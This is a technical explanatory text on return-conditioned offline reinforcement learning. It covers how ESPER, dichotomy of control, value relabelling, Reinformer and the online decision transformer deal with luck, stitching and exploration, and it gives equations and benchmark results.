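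With perfect training, this condition is also sufficient. In the game with the popular bad action, the label "earned 1" violates the condition if the result counts as part of the next state, because the good action succeeds in 100% of the episodes with this label instead of its usual 90%. The label "chose the good action" satisfies the condition. Replacing each action's label with the average return of its episodes gives 0.9 for the good action and 0.1 for the bad one. A lucky win with the bad action is then labelled 0.1, and a model given a target of 0.9 always chooses the good action.

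In longer episodes, nobody knows in advance which labels satisfy the condition, so their method, ESPER, learns them in three stages:

1. A network assigns each episode to a cluster $c$, in competition with another network that predicts the next state.
2. A third network learns the average return in each cluster.
3. An ordinary decision transformer trains on the original actions, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

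The loss for the clustering network is

$$L=-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p(a_t\mid s_t,c)+\beta_{\text{adv}}\log p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,c).$$

The first term rewards clusters that help predict the actions. The second penalises clusters that help predict the next state, since these contain information about luck. Without the first term, the network could put every episode in the same cluster.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER in three games of chance. Their gambling game has three actions, and the data come from random play. One action always gives a return of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. With a target of 1, exact return conditioning selects this gamble a third of the time and the safe action otherwise, for an average return of −0.17.

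In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to put a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data come from a strong player and half from one who puts every piece in that column and wins only if the opponent fails to block. In a shortened version of 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the player earns 1 for building a 128 tile and otherwise nothing. The table gives the best average return, with the target return tuned for the decision transformer and ESPER. The maximum return is 1 in every game.

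| | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are means over three seeds. The decision transformer's figure for Connect Four is doubtful, because the paper's text gives its best average as no more than 0.2, and a return-conditioned network without a transformer scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than the decision transformer on either figure, but it is unclear by how much, or whether the decision transformer beat Q-learning. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the five million recorded steps did not improve the decision transformer, as expected if the problem is luck and not a shortage of examples.

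In a deterministic world, luck doesn't affect returns, so each of ESPER's clusters can contain a single episode, and the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL running datasets, ESPER scores 64.2 on average, compared with 62.7 for the decision transformer in the same experiments. Those tasks involve little or no chance, which helps explain why standard benchmarks did not expose the problem.

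Among other objections, Yang and colleagues showed that the original proof was wrong for policies that see only the current state. Suppose a player makes two choices between 0 and 1, and one cluster contains the episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A policy without memory learns to choose 0 and 1 equally often at each step, so half of its episodes are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which belong to another cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, which now requires a policy with memory, but report that policies without memory work well in practice.

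Another objection is that two very different behaviours may have the same average return, so a model conditioned on that average would mix them. Yang and colleagues also write that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards. This matters less if the clustering network receives only states and actions, as in the published pseudocode, because luck that affects only the reward then averages out within a cluster. In practice, ESPER also depends on a good model of the environment and a delicate competition between two networks, and Paster and colleagues say that the resulting clusters can vary between runs.

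ESPER borrows the expected return from value-based learning. In practice, the network that predicts it takes the state, action and cluster as inputs, so it is close to a value function for each type of behaviour. It learns from the returns of complete episodes and uses neither the Bellman equation nor a maximum over actions. The user still asks for a high return, but that return is now an average that the recorded behaviour achieved.

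### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Yang and colleagues removed the return from the policy's input altogether. In their method, called dichotomy of control, a network summarises what happens later in a recorded episode as a list of numbers $z$, and the policy learns to predict the actions given $z$. Training restricts what $z$ may contain:

$$I(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0 .$$

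Here $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not change the probabilities of the other. The summary may therefore reveal which actions the player will take, but not how the dice will fall. The program enforces this approximately, using a network trained to distinguish the actual reward and next state from randomly drawn ones. It penalises the summary to the extent that the summary makes this network more accurate.

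To act, the program needs two more networks. One learns which summaries are plausible from a given starting state, and the other learns $V(z)$, the average return of the recorded episodes with summary $z$. At the start of an episode, the program draws many values of $z$ and gives the policy the one with the highest $V(z)$. In the game with the popular bad action, $z$ can only record which action the player chose, so the program compares average returns of 0.9 and 0.1 and picks the good action.

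Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen policy earns $V(z)$ on average if the constraints hold exactly and training is perfect. This holds because the right-hand factor in the product at the start of this section no longer depends on the label when $z$ replaces $g$. The policy's episodes then have the same distribution as the recorded ones with that $z$, and so the same average return.

They tested dichotomy of control on this game, with 1,000 recorded choices and various levels of chance. Return conditioning and cloning the successful episodes both chose each action half the time at every level. Dichotomy of control performed as well as always choosing the better action.

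FrozenLake, a harder test, is a 4 × 4 grid of ice on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. For each level of slipperiness, the researchers collected 100 episodes from a trained agent, replacing its actions with random ones at a fixed probability. When this probability was 30%, the decision transformer did about as well as dichotomy of control. At 50%, dichotomy of control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the decision transformer was little better than plain cloning, while dichotomy of control still performed reasonably well. This agrees with the theory, since poor data contain more episodes that succeeded mainly by luck.

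The comparison also included a more common technique that limits the total information in $z$ without distinguishing actions from chance. On FrozenLake with the poorest data, it did no better than the decision transformer. On simulated robots with random disturbances to their movements, both this technique and dichotomy of control generally beat the decision transformer, and dichotomy of control had its clearest advantage on the harder robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The more common technique was sensitive to how strongly it limited information, and it failed on Reacher when the limit was poorly set.

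Dichotomy of control takes more from value-based learning than ESPER does. It estimates expected returns and also picks the largest, so it explicitly maximises expected return over the behaviours in the data. But it chooses one $z$ for the whole episode, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve the problem of combining parts of different episodes.

### Adding a critic

Another option is to let a learned value function, called a critic, influence the policy during training. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. Because the critic averages over good and bad luck, it can assign a low value to an action even when that action appears in the highest-return episodes.

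Yang and Zhang's Q-Align DT (2026), described earlier, also trains a policy with a value function, and the game with the safe action shows how this correction would work. Raising the target from 0.9 to 1 moves the imitated action from the safe choice to the gamble. An accurate critic values these actions at 0.9 and 0.1. Because the higher target led to a worse action, the ranking term adds a penalty proportional to the difference of 0.8. The imitation term still favours the gamble, because every recorded episode with a return of 1 contains it. The model's choice depends on the relative strength of the two terms.

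Yang and Zhang's running tasks involve little chance, so high scores on them do not show how well the method handles luck. A critic also brings back the main risk of offline value learning, which is overestimating a rarely tried action. This risk is small in the game with the popular bad action. With 100 recorded trials of the good action, the standard error of its estimated value is only about 0.03, while the two actions' values differ by 0.8. With only two or three trials, a critic could easily misjudge the good action, whereas return conditioning would rarely choose it.

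## Combining parts of different episodes

Return conditioning is limited even in a deterministic environment. A perfectly trained model can then achieve any return that the data cover, but it has no example of how to earn more than the best recorded episode did. Earning more requires stitching, which means joining good parts of different episodes into behaviour better than any of them. Dynamic programming can do this because it evaluates each step separately, but a model trained on the returns of whole episodes generally cannot.

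### Why a return label gets in the way

In the two-round game, the data contain only "take then pass" and "pass then take", and taking twice would earn 8. Q-learning values one move at a time, so a take in round two is worth the same whichever episode it comes from. It therefore values the opening take at 8 and the opening pass at 4. This calculation requires only one player who took in round one and one who took in round two.

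A decision transformer labels the opening take with a return-to-go of 4, because the player who made it then passed. The opening pass is also labelled 4. With a target of 4, the model therefore opens with a take half the time and a pass half the time. After a take, the target drops to 0 and the model passes. After a pass, the target stays at 4 and the model takes. It earns 4 either way. No move in the data has a label of 8, so a target of 8 has no example to match.

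Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, attribute the limit on the model's return to the rule of subtracting each reward received from the target. Under this rule, a target that starts within the data always equals the return-to-go of some recorded episode, and the model's return cannot exceed that of the best recorded episode.

An example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that dropping the rule is not enough. The environment is deterministic, with three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two-step episodes. One group of players starts in $s_0$ and takes each of two actions equally often. One action leads to $s_2$, where these players always choose badly and earn nothing. The other group starts in $s_1$, moves to $s_2$ and makes the good choice, which earns 1. The user then starts the model in $s_0$.

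The best plan is to move to $s_2$ and make the good choice there. Dynamic programming finds this plan because the good choice makes $s_2$ worth 1, which makes moving there from $s_0$ worth 1 too. But every recorded episode from $s_0$ earned 0, so conditioning on a target of 1 is undefined there. With a target of 0, the model moves to $s_2$ half the time and then copies the bad choice, so it always earns 0.

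If the user keeps the target at 0 in $s_0$ but raises it to 1 in $s_2$, a model that sees only the current state now makes the good choice in $s_2$ and earns 1 in half of its episodes. It loses the other half at the first step, where both actions have the same label. A decision transformer may earn less, because it also sees that the episode began in $s_0$, and no recorded player with that history made the good choice. Unlimited data would not help in either case.

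### The price of a rare return

Sometimes the data could contain the best episode, but only with a tiny probability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with another game without chance, which lasts $H$ steps. Players first choose either a good branch or a poor one, each half the time. In the good branch, one action earns 1 point per step, but players choose it only one time in ten. In the poor branch, the corresponding action earns half a point, and players choose it half the time. Any other action ends the rewards for the rest of the episode.

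To earn $k$ points in the good branch, a player has to choose the rewarding action $k$ times, and the probability of this falls as $0.1^k$. In the poor branch the player has to choose it $2k$ times, with a probability that falls as $0.5^{2k}=0.25^k$. A return of 5 is therefore dozens of times more likely to have come from the poor branch, and a model with a target of 5 will nearly always go there. Raising the target to 6 or 7 makes this choice even more likely.

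Only returns above $H/2$, which the poor branch cannot reach, point to the good branch. At most one episode in $10^{H/2}$ earns that much. With 20 steps, a user would need about ten billion episodes to expect a single example. (A target of 0 also favours the good branch, where early failure is more common, but the model then copies the failures.)

Dynamic programming needs far less data here. The rules are the same at every step, so the data only has to include each action a few times in each state. One episode in 20 contains the rewarding action of the good branch, so a few hundred episodes would be enough. Return conditioning needs whole episodes that earned the target return, and these can become exponentially rarer as episodes get longer.

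### Experiments with a moving point, a maze and a pen

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a simulated point that moves on a plane and has to reach a region in the centre. The data came from a random walk that tended to drift towards the top right. They compared the decision transformer and RvS with two value-based methods: implicit Q-learning (IQL), and TD3+BC, which combines a learned value function with a cloning term. Each method had three seeds. The scores appear only in bar charts, but the paper describes the outcomes under three reward functions:

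| Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Neither return-conditioned model learned to earn a positive return |
| 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Both still had difficulty, though less |
| 1 in the goal region, decreasing gradually with distance | Both did well, but IQL did better |

The ring has a larger area than the goal region, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more points in the ring than it gains at the goal. Its return is then lower than if it had never come near the goal. Without the ring, a walk has a positive return only if it reached the goal. With the gradual reward, returns also differ between walks that came close and walks that did not. TD3+BC sometimes trained unstably even with the gradual reward, so using a value function did not guarantee success.

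They also built two datasets to test stitching. In the easier one, some episodes go upwards from the starting region, and others go from the left side to the goal. A model can succeed by following the first kind until it meets the second. RvS did this almost as well as the value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely and always continued to the top. The harder dataset adds episodes that leave the starting region to the right, and RvS failed on it too. RvS reverted to the behaviour policy when its target was too high, which happened to lead to the right place in the easier dataset.

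On the D4RL benchmark, the value-based methods did better on most datasets. Their lead was clearest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and the recorded behaviour is highly random. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that the decision transformer scored 59.2 in the smallest maze and 0 in the medium-sized one. Luck does not explain the failure, because the robot's movement in these mazes involves no chance.

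The ranking changed when a robotic hand had to manipulate a pen and the data consisted of 25 human demonstrations. The decision transformer did best, IQL performed about as well as RvS, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. Return conditioning had an advantage here because the data was good but scarce, not because it could join episodes. Imitating the demonstrations worked well because they already contained good behaviour, while 25 episodes covered too few situations to estimate values reliably. On another pen dataset, with 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based methods recovered.

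### Shortest paths from random walks

The introductory example in Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper seems to contradict all this. Their model, trained only on random walks through a graph, produced nearly the shortest possible paths to a goal. They describe the result as policy improvement "without the need for dynamic programming".

The preference for short paths came from the program, which multiplied the model's predicted probability of each path length $k$ by $(11-k)^{10}$. The paper's appendix shows that it did this again at every node. Suppose half of the recorded walks through a node reached the goal in one more step and the other half in five. A model that started on one of the slower walks would normally arrive with a target of five steps. If the program chooses the target again at that node, it multiplies the probability of one step by $10^{10}$ and that of five steps by $6^{10}$,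 so it selects the one-step target over 99% of the time. The next move can then come from a different recorded walk than the previous move did. In a network where moves have no random outcomes, choosing again at each node partly replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation.

Choosing a new target return at each step is not enough to join parts of different episodes. The model predicted each return from the history, including its own earlier return tokens. A path with six steps left has five left after the next move, so an exact model would give a one-step target zero probability, and multiplying by a factor could not change that. Joining therefore also depends on the network relying more on the current node than on the path that led to it. This is a sensible generalisation for random walks, since the walker's next move depends only on the current node.

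According to the appendix, 15.8% of the generated paths joined segments of different walks, and the others followed a segment already in the data. Chen and colleagues don't report a run without the added preference or one that applied it only at the start, so it is unclear how many of the joined paths required a new choice at every node. The data were also unusually favourable, with 10,000 recorded moves among only 20 nodes. Chen and colleagues left the added preference out of all their other experiments, so the example is weak evidence that a standard decision transformer can stitch.

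### Learned values as labels

One remedy is to correct the labels before training. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first trained a value function $\hat V$ with conservative Q-learning. They then worked backwards through each recorded episode and replaced its return-to-go labels $R_t$ by the rule

$$R_{t-1}=r_{t-1}+\max\big(R_t,\;\hat V(s_t)\big),$$

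where $r_{t-1}$ is the reward received between the two steps. If the value function predicts more from a state than the recorded player went on to earn, the higher number becomes the label. An ordinary decision transformer then trains on the new labels.

With accurate values, relabelling raises the label of the opening take in the two-round game from 4 to 4 + 4 = 8 and leaves the opening pass at 4. A target of 8 now selects the take, and after the reward the remaining target of 4 requires another take. The history still influences the model's second move, and no recorded player took in both rounds, so whether the model takes again depends on the network.

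Yamagata and colleagues first tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid, using 100 random episodes from which they had removed a nearly optimal one. Averaged over ten seeds, the decision transformer earned 15.9 points, conservative Q-learning 40.0 and the relabelled model 42.2. They then used D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, which Fu and colleagues had designed to test stitching. The table gives mean scores over five seeds when the only reward is at the goal.

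| Maze | Decision transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled with discounting | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

Discounting made such a difference because the value function was trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduced a reward 200 steps away to 13% of its size. The recorded returns were not discounted, so the learned values were often too low to replace them. Discounting the returns as well put both on the same scale. For the large maze, however, Yamagata and colleagues changed the factor to 0.999, and they acknowledge tuning such settings with access to the environment.

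A further experiment measured stitching more directly by removing the best episodes from Hopper's medium-replay data, up to half of the total, and comparing each method with the best episode that remained. Conservative Q-learning generally outperformed that episode once any were removed, while the decision transformer never outperformed it. The relabelled model also outperformed it when 40% or 50% of the episodes were removed.

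Relabelling can also reduce performance if the value estimates are wrong. When Yamagata and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step of each episode, conservative Q-learning overestimated the values of many states in Walker's medium-replay data. The decision transformer scored 51.6 on this data, but the relabelled model scored 29.6. A more pessimistic value function raised the relabelled model's score to 46.9, although scores varied widely between seeds.

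The network in this method still imitates, but the actions it imitates are labelled with estimates of the best achievable return. Q-learning does the maximisation before the transformer is trained on the data. The rule only raises labels, so a return that was high because of luck stays high, and the method does not solve the problem described in the previous section.

*ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, goes further and replaces the return with an estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than the value of its state. In the simplest version, the label is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. $Q$ averages over what may happen next, so the label does not depend on how the recorded episode ended, and a lucky outcome does not inflate it. If the value functions describe the best play found in the data, both takes in the two-round game have an advantage of 0 and both passes have −4. Another network predicts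 the highest advantage available in each state, and the model uses that as its target, so the user does not have to supply one. Gao and colleagues report effective stitching and scores on a par with leading offline methods. Their model selects high-value actions almost directly, so maximisation is part of both the labels and the choice of target.

### Choosing the best recorded return at every step

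Other methods avoid a learned value function of this kind and change the target return while the model acts. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trains the transformer to predict the highest return-to-go that the data support, and then to predict an action given that return. At every step, the transformer predicts a new target instead of the last reward being subtracted from the old one.

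One example is a maze with two recorded episodes. The first passes a junction and misses the goal, for a return of 0. The second begins elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the goal, for a return of 1. To reach the goal from the first episode's start, the model needs a target return of 0 at the start and 1 at the junction. The usual rule, which subtracts each reward received from the target, cannot make this change because the agent receives no reward on the way to the junction.

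To predict a high return instead of an average one, Zhuang and colleagues use expectile regression. If $g$ is the recorded return-to-go and $\hat g$ the prediction, the loss is

$$L=\big|m-\mathbb 1[g<\hat g]\big|\,(g-\hat g)^2 .$$

With $m=0.5$, this is ordinary squared error, and the best prediction is the mean. With $m=0.99$, a prediction that is too low is penalised 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If 10% of the recorded episodes earned 1 from the junction and the rest earned 0, the best prediction rises from 0.1 to about 0.92. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the best prediction approaches the highest recorded return as $m$ approaches 1 and never exceeds it.

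They conclude that the predicted returns stay within the data, but Liu and colleagues dispute this. If 10% of episodes earned 1 and the rest earned 0, the prediction for $m=0.99$ is 0.92, which lies between the recorded returns but which no episode earned. If only 1% had earned 1, the prediction would be 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore also use quantile regression, which replaces the squared error with an absolute one. When 10% of episodes earned 1, the 95% quantile is 1 and the 85% quantile is 0.

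In their experiment with a moving point, episodes from the left led to the goal and episodes from the bottom did not. The model had to start at the bottom and combine parts of both to reach the goal. When 10% of the data came from the left, both kinds of regression succeeded with a setting of 0.95 and failed with 0.85. With only 1% from the left, both succeeded with 0.99 and failed with 0.90. The setting thus has to reflect how rare good returns are, so a version of the coverage problem remains.

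Conditioning on history is a problem here too, because Reinformer predicts the highest return from the recent steps as well as the current state. If the history must match exactly, one that began at the maze's start has only one recorded continuation, with a return of 0. The network has to generalise across histories to raise its prediction to 1 at the junction. Zhuang and colleagues report that Reinformer outperforms other sequence models, especially on tasks that need stitching, so networks can evidently generalise in this way to some extent.

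The Elastic Decision Transformer of Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) addresses this by varying how much history the model receives when acting. According to Gao and colleagues, a short context lets the model recover from a bad history and switch to a better action, while a long one keeps its behaviour steady. In the two-round game, a model whose context includes an opening take can only copy the pass that followed it. If the context leaves out the opening, the model can also copy a take from the other episode, provided that the target is 4. Shortening the context therefore makes joining possible, but the preference for the better continuation has to come from the return estimate, for which this method also uses expectile regression.

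### From the best recorded return to dynamic programming

Liu and colleagues analyse the idea in its simplest form, for a policy that sees only the state and the step number. At each step, the target is the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from that state and step. They prove that, in an environment without randomness, this does at least as well as choosing any starting target and subtracting each reward received.

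The model still does not find the best policy. In the two-round game, the highest recorded return-to-go in round one is 4, and both opening moves earned it. The model picks each move half the time and then takes in round two, so it averages 6. This is more than the 4 of any recorded episode but less than the 8 of a maximiser. The model chooses the best continuation from whichever state it reaches, but it does not consider those continuations when choosing which state to move to.

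On the nine running datasets, Liu and colleagues compared this method with RvS at three fixed targets. RvS averaged between 54.5 and 58.2 points, depending on the target, and the new method averaged 66.9 with quantile regression. Picking the best of the three targets for each dataset raises the RvS average to 65.2, so most of the gain on these tasks comes from not having to choose a target. AntMaze is a better test of stitching, and the table gives mean scores for two of its mazes. The rows with the best recorded return use quantile regression.

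| Model | Small maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| RvS, fixed target (0.9) | 57.2 | 0.2 |
| RvS, best recorded return | 64.8 | 0.5 |
| Decision transformer | 59.2 | 0 |
| Decision transformer, best recorded return | 71.4 | 3.4 |
| Best recorded return and a value function | 97.4 | 48.4 |
| QT | 96.7 | 59.3 |

QT trains its policy to raise the estimated value of its actions. Liu and colleagues added the same component to their own method for the fifth row. In the medium maze, choosing the best recorded return hardly helped until they added it. The three-state example suggests a reason. If no recorded episode went from the robot's current position to the goal, the highest recorded return is 0, which can't guide the robot toward the goal.

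Their theoretical solution is to relabel the data repeatedly. In each pass, the program works backwards through every episode and replaces the return-to-go at step $h$ by

$$g_h \leftarrow \max\big(r_h+f(s_{h+1}),\; r_h+g_{h+1}\big),$$

where $f(s_{h+1})$ is the highest label that any episode had in the next state after the previous pass. In the two-round game, one pass raises the label of the opening take to 4 + 4 = 8 and leaves the pass at 4. Choosing the highest label at each step then produces two takes. Liu and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

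They present the relabelling as an extension of return conditioning towards dynamic programming, and distinguish it from dynamic programming because each pass uses only labels from the previous pass. The difference is slight, because value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, also computes each new estimate from the previous ones. The labels of 8 and 4 are also the values that Q-learning assigns to the two moves. Choosing the best recorded return once is still imitation with a well-chosen target, but when the program relabels repeatedly, it maximises return, and the network only has to copy the actions with the highest labels.

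Relabelling and the Bellman equation give different results when outcomes depend on chance. If the data also contained a player who opened with a winning draw, relabelling would give that draw a label of 10 + 4 = 14 and rank it above the take. The Bellman equation averages over wins and losses before comparing the moves, so it values the draw at 6 and still ranks the take higher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can fail in stochastic environments and leave the problem open.

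## Online training with a buffer of whole episodes

A model can imitate only recorded episodes. To supply new ones, *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) pretrains a decision transformer on recorded data, then lets it act and retrains it on its own episodes. The loss is still an imitation loss, so any preference for high returns comes from how the program collects and selects the episodes.

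### The algorithm

1. Pretrain the model on the offline data.
2. Fill a buffer with the offline episodes that earned the highest returns (1,000 for the running tasks, 1,500 for the mazes).
3. Let the model play one complete episode with a target of twice the expert's return, sampling each action from the predicted distribution.
4. Add this episode to the buffer and remove the oldest one.
5. Replace the episode's target returns with the returns-to-go that it actually earned.
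6. Make 300 gradient steps, each on 256 windows of 20 steps drawn from the buffer.
7. Return to step 3.

For Hopper, the researchers set the target return to 7,200 when the model collects data and to 3,600, roughly an expert's return, when they test it. In tests, the model also takes the mean of its action distribution instead of a random sample. Zheng and colleagues found that the mean action generally gives a higher return, but that sampled actions produce more varied training data.

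The pretraining in step 1 lasts only 5,000 to 10,000 updates, compared with 100,000 for a model that will stay offline, because pretraining to convergence seemed to hurt exploration. The network is larger than the 2021 original, with four layers, four attention heads and embeddings of 512 numbers.

### Why the buffer holds whole episodes

Most online methods store single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This is enough for Q-learning, because the Bellman equation needs only the reward and an estimate of the next state's value. The program can therefore update the network after every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

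A decision transformer needs the return-to-go, which a single transition does not contain. In the four-round game, a take in round two could have a return-to-go of 4, 14 or 24, depending on later rewards, so the program has to wait until the episode is over to calculate it. The model also needs the preceding steps as context for each action, which a buffer of separate transitions in random order would not provide.

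The drawback is less frequent updating. An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so the program makes 300 updates for every 1,000 steps of play. In the same experiments, implicit Q-learning (IQL) made one update per step.

### One episode before and after relabelling

Suppose the model plays the four-round game. The best policy takes every time and earns 16, so the target for collecting data is 32. The model draws and loses in the first round, takes in the second, draws and wins in the third, and takes in the fourth, for a return of 18.

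| Round | Action | Reward | Target during play | Label for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draw | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| 2 | take | 4 | 32 | 18 |
| 3 | draw | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| 4 | take | 4 | 18 | 4 |

The target falls by each reward received, as it does offline, but it ends 14 points too high because the episode earned 18 instead of 32. Relabelling subtracts 14 from the target in every row. Otherwise, the model would learn from the last row that a take in the final round earns 18, when it earns 4. Zheng and colleagues call this step hindsight return relabelling. They adapted it from a technique that trains agents to reach goals by relabelling a failed attempt with the place the agent did reach.

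Relabelling makes the return label match the rewards actually received, but those rewards still depend partly on luck. For example, the losing draw in round one gets a label of 18, the same as the take that followed it.

Zheng and colleagues compared training with and without relabelling on Hopper's medium data, using five runs. Without relabelling, the return quickly levelled off at a low value. The game shows why. If the program stored the episode under the target of 32, training would make the model more likely to repeat the same actions the next time it received that target. This would happen for every episode, good or bad, so the model would just learn to imitate its own behaviour.

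With relabelling, the buffer contains no example of a return of 32, and in Hopper it contains none of 7,200, which is more than any policy can achieve. The model's behaviour at the exploration target therefore depends on how it generalises from the highest returns in the buffer. Relabelling is also suited only to an imitation loss. Luo and Zhu (2026) found in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* that it destabilises common policy gradient methods.

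### Random actions and a floor on entropy

For continuous controls, the original decision transformer outputs one action per input, which gives it little variety to learn from when it plays. The online version outputs a normal distribution for each component of the action, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss for one recorded component $a$ is its negative log-likelihood,

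$$-\log\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

A larger $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the second term. If $\sigma$ were constant, minimising this loss would be equivalent to minimising the squared error used in 2021.

As the predictions improve, the loss favours a smaller $\sigma$, and the model explores less. Zheng and colleagues counteract this with a lower limit on the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its actions are. The training problem becomes

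$$\min_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_\theta\ge\beta ,$$

where $J$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions and $H_\theta$ is the average entropy of the policy over the steps in the training windows. The limit $\beta$ is minus the number of action components. Hopper's actions have three components, so its limit is −3 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative). If each component contributes equally, the limit corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.09 for actions that range from −1 to 1.

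The program enforces the limit with an adjustable weight $\lambda\ge 0$. It alternates between changing the network to lower $J-\lambda H_\theta$ and changing $\lambda$ to lower $\lambda(H_\theta-\beta)$, using a gradient step for each. The weight rises when the entropy is below the limit and falls when the entropy is above it. In one Hopper run, the entropy stayed above the limit and $\lambda$ went to zero. On Walker, five runs with very different initial values of $\lambda$ all ended at the same value between 0 and 1.

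The limit applies to the average entropy over a window, not to each step. With a window of two steps, entropies of −5 and −1 average −3 and are therefore allowed. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with soft actor-critic (SAC), an online method that maximises expected return with an entropy requirement at every step. *OnDeFog* (2026), which builds on the online decision transformer, explains that the policy benefits because it can explore where a different action does little harm and stay precise at critical steps. But the loss favours low entropy where the recorded actions are easy to predict, and those may not be the critical steps, since the loss does not measure harm.

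The program also computes the entropy at the returns in the buffer, not at the exploration target, so how widely the model explores when given a target of 7,200 again depends on how it generalises.

Training was more stable when the policy was stochastic. Zheng and colleagues ran the same loop on Hopper with a deterministic policy trained on squared error, averaging five runs for each of two network sizes. With the small network, the deterministic policy began to decline after 600,000 online steps. With the large one, it improved at first, then quickly deteriorated and fluctuated. The stochastic policy remained stable with both networks.

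The model still learns to predict recorded actions. Its objective combines the likelihood of those actions with an entropy term, whereas SAC adds entropy to expected return. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues describe the method as "purely supervised learning of action sequences" and classify it as an online conditional cloning algorithm.

### Where the preference for high returns enters

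As in the offline case, the user's choice of target introduces a preference for high returns at test time. Online training can introduce this preference in three more ways, and the strength of each depends on the task.

The buffer starts with the best 1,000 offline episodes. According to the episode counts in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), this is the top 46% of Hopper's medium data and the top 84% of Walker's. HalfCheetah's medium dataset has exactly 1,000 episodes, so the buffer starts with all of them. After that, the program removes the oldest episodes regardless of return, so a poor new episode can displace a good old one. The upside-down agents of Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, kept only their best episodes. Zheng and colleagues also tried starting with randomly chosen episodes. Over ten runs this did only slightly worse, so the initial selection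 cannot account for most of the improvement.

A high target return during exploration should produce better episodes for the buffer, if the model responds to it. The exact value matters little. Final scores on eight running datasets averaged 75.6 when the target was twice the expert's return and 73.8 when it equalled the expert's return. On Hopper, targets above twice the expert's return led to slightly lower and more variable results.

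Zheng and colleagues also tested a target that rises with experience, set at a fixed percentile of the returns in the buffer. Higher percentiles worked better than lower ones, and the constant target of 7,200 worked best. The essay on generative modelling favoured this percentile rule for its caution, but on Hopper the more cautious targets performed worse. The comparison is not quite even, because low-return Hopper episodes end early, so the runs with low percentiles collected fewer steps.

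**Sampling by length.** To draw a training window, the program first picks an episode with probability proportional to its length, then a random position within it. An episode of 1,000 steps is picked five times as often as one of 200. This is meant to give all windows an equal chance, but longer episodes in Hopper usually have higher returns, because every step earns reward until a fall ends the episode. Zheng and colleagues compared sampling by length with sampling by return and found that length and return were highly correlated in many of the datasets.

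In HalfCheetah, every recorded episode has the same length, so sampling by length makes each equally likely to be drawn. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, a longer episode is no better than a shorter one. If reaching the goal ends the episode, sampling by length favours slow and failed attempts.

### Results after 200,000 online steps

Zheng and colleagues compared the method with IQL, which they also pretrained offline and then trained online. The scores are means over ten seeds, in D4RL points.

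| Dataset | Online decision transformer, offline only | After 200,000 steps | IQL, offline only | After 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 66.95 | 97.54 | 63.81 | 66.79 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.64 | 88.89 | 92.13 | 96.23 |
| Walker, medium | 72.19 | 76.79 | 79.89 | 80.33 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.92 | 76.86 | 73.67 | 70.55 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.72 | 42.16 | 47.37 | 47.41 |
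| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 39.99 | 40.42 | 44.10 | 44.14 |
| Ant, medium | 91.33 | 90.79 | 99.92 | 100.85 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 86.56 | 91.57 | 91.21 | 91.36 |
| AntMaze, small | 53.10 | 88.50 | 87.10 | 89.50 |
| AntMaze, small, diverse | 50.20 | 56.00 | 64.40 | 56.80 |

The online decision transformer gained 49.72 points in total across the eight running datasets, while IQL gained 5.56. IQL started higher, so the final totals are close, at 605.02 and 597.66 respectively. Hopper's medium dataset accounts for 30.59 points of the online decision transformer's gain. On the other seven, the online decision transformer gained 2.7 points on average and finished 23 points behind IQL in total.

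The small maze shows the other large gain, from 53.1 to 88.5, which brings the model level with IQL. On the diverse version of the maze the gain is 5.8. (The paper prints 7.99, which matches a final score of 58.19 in its appendix instead of the 56.00 in the main results.)

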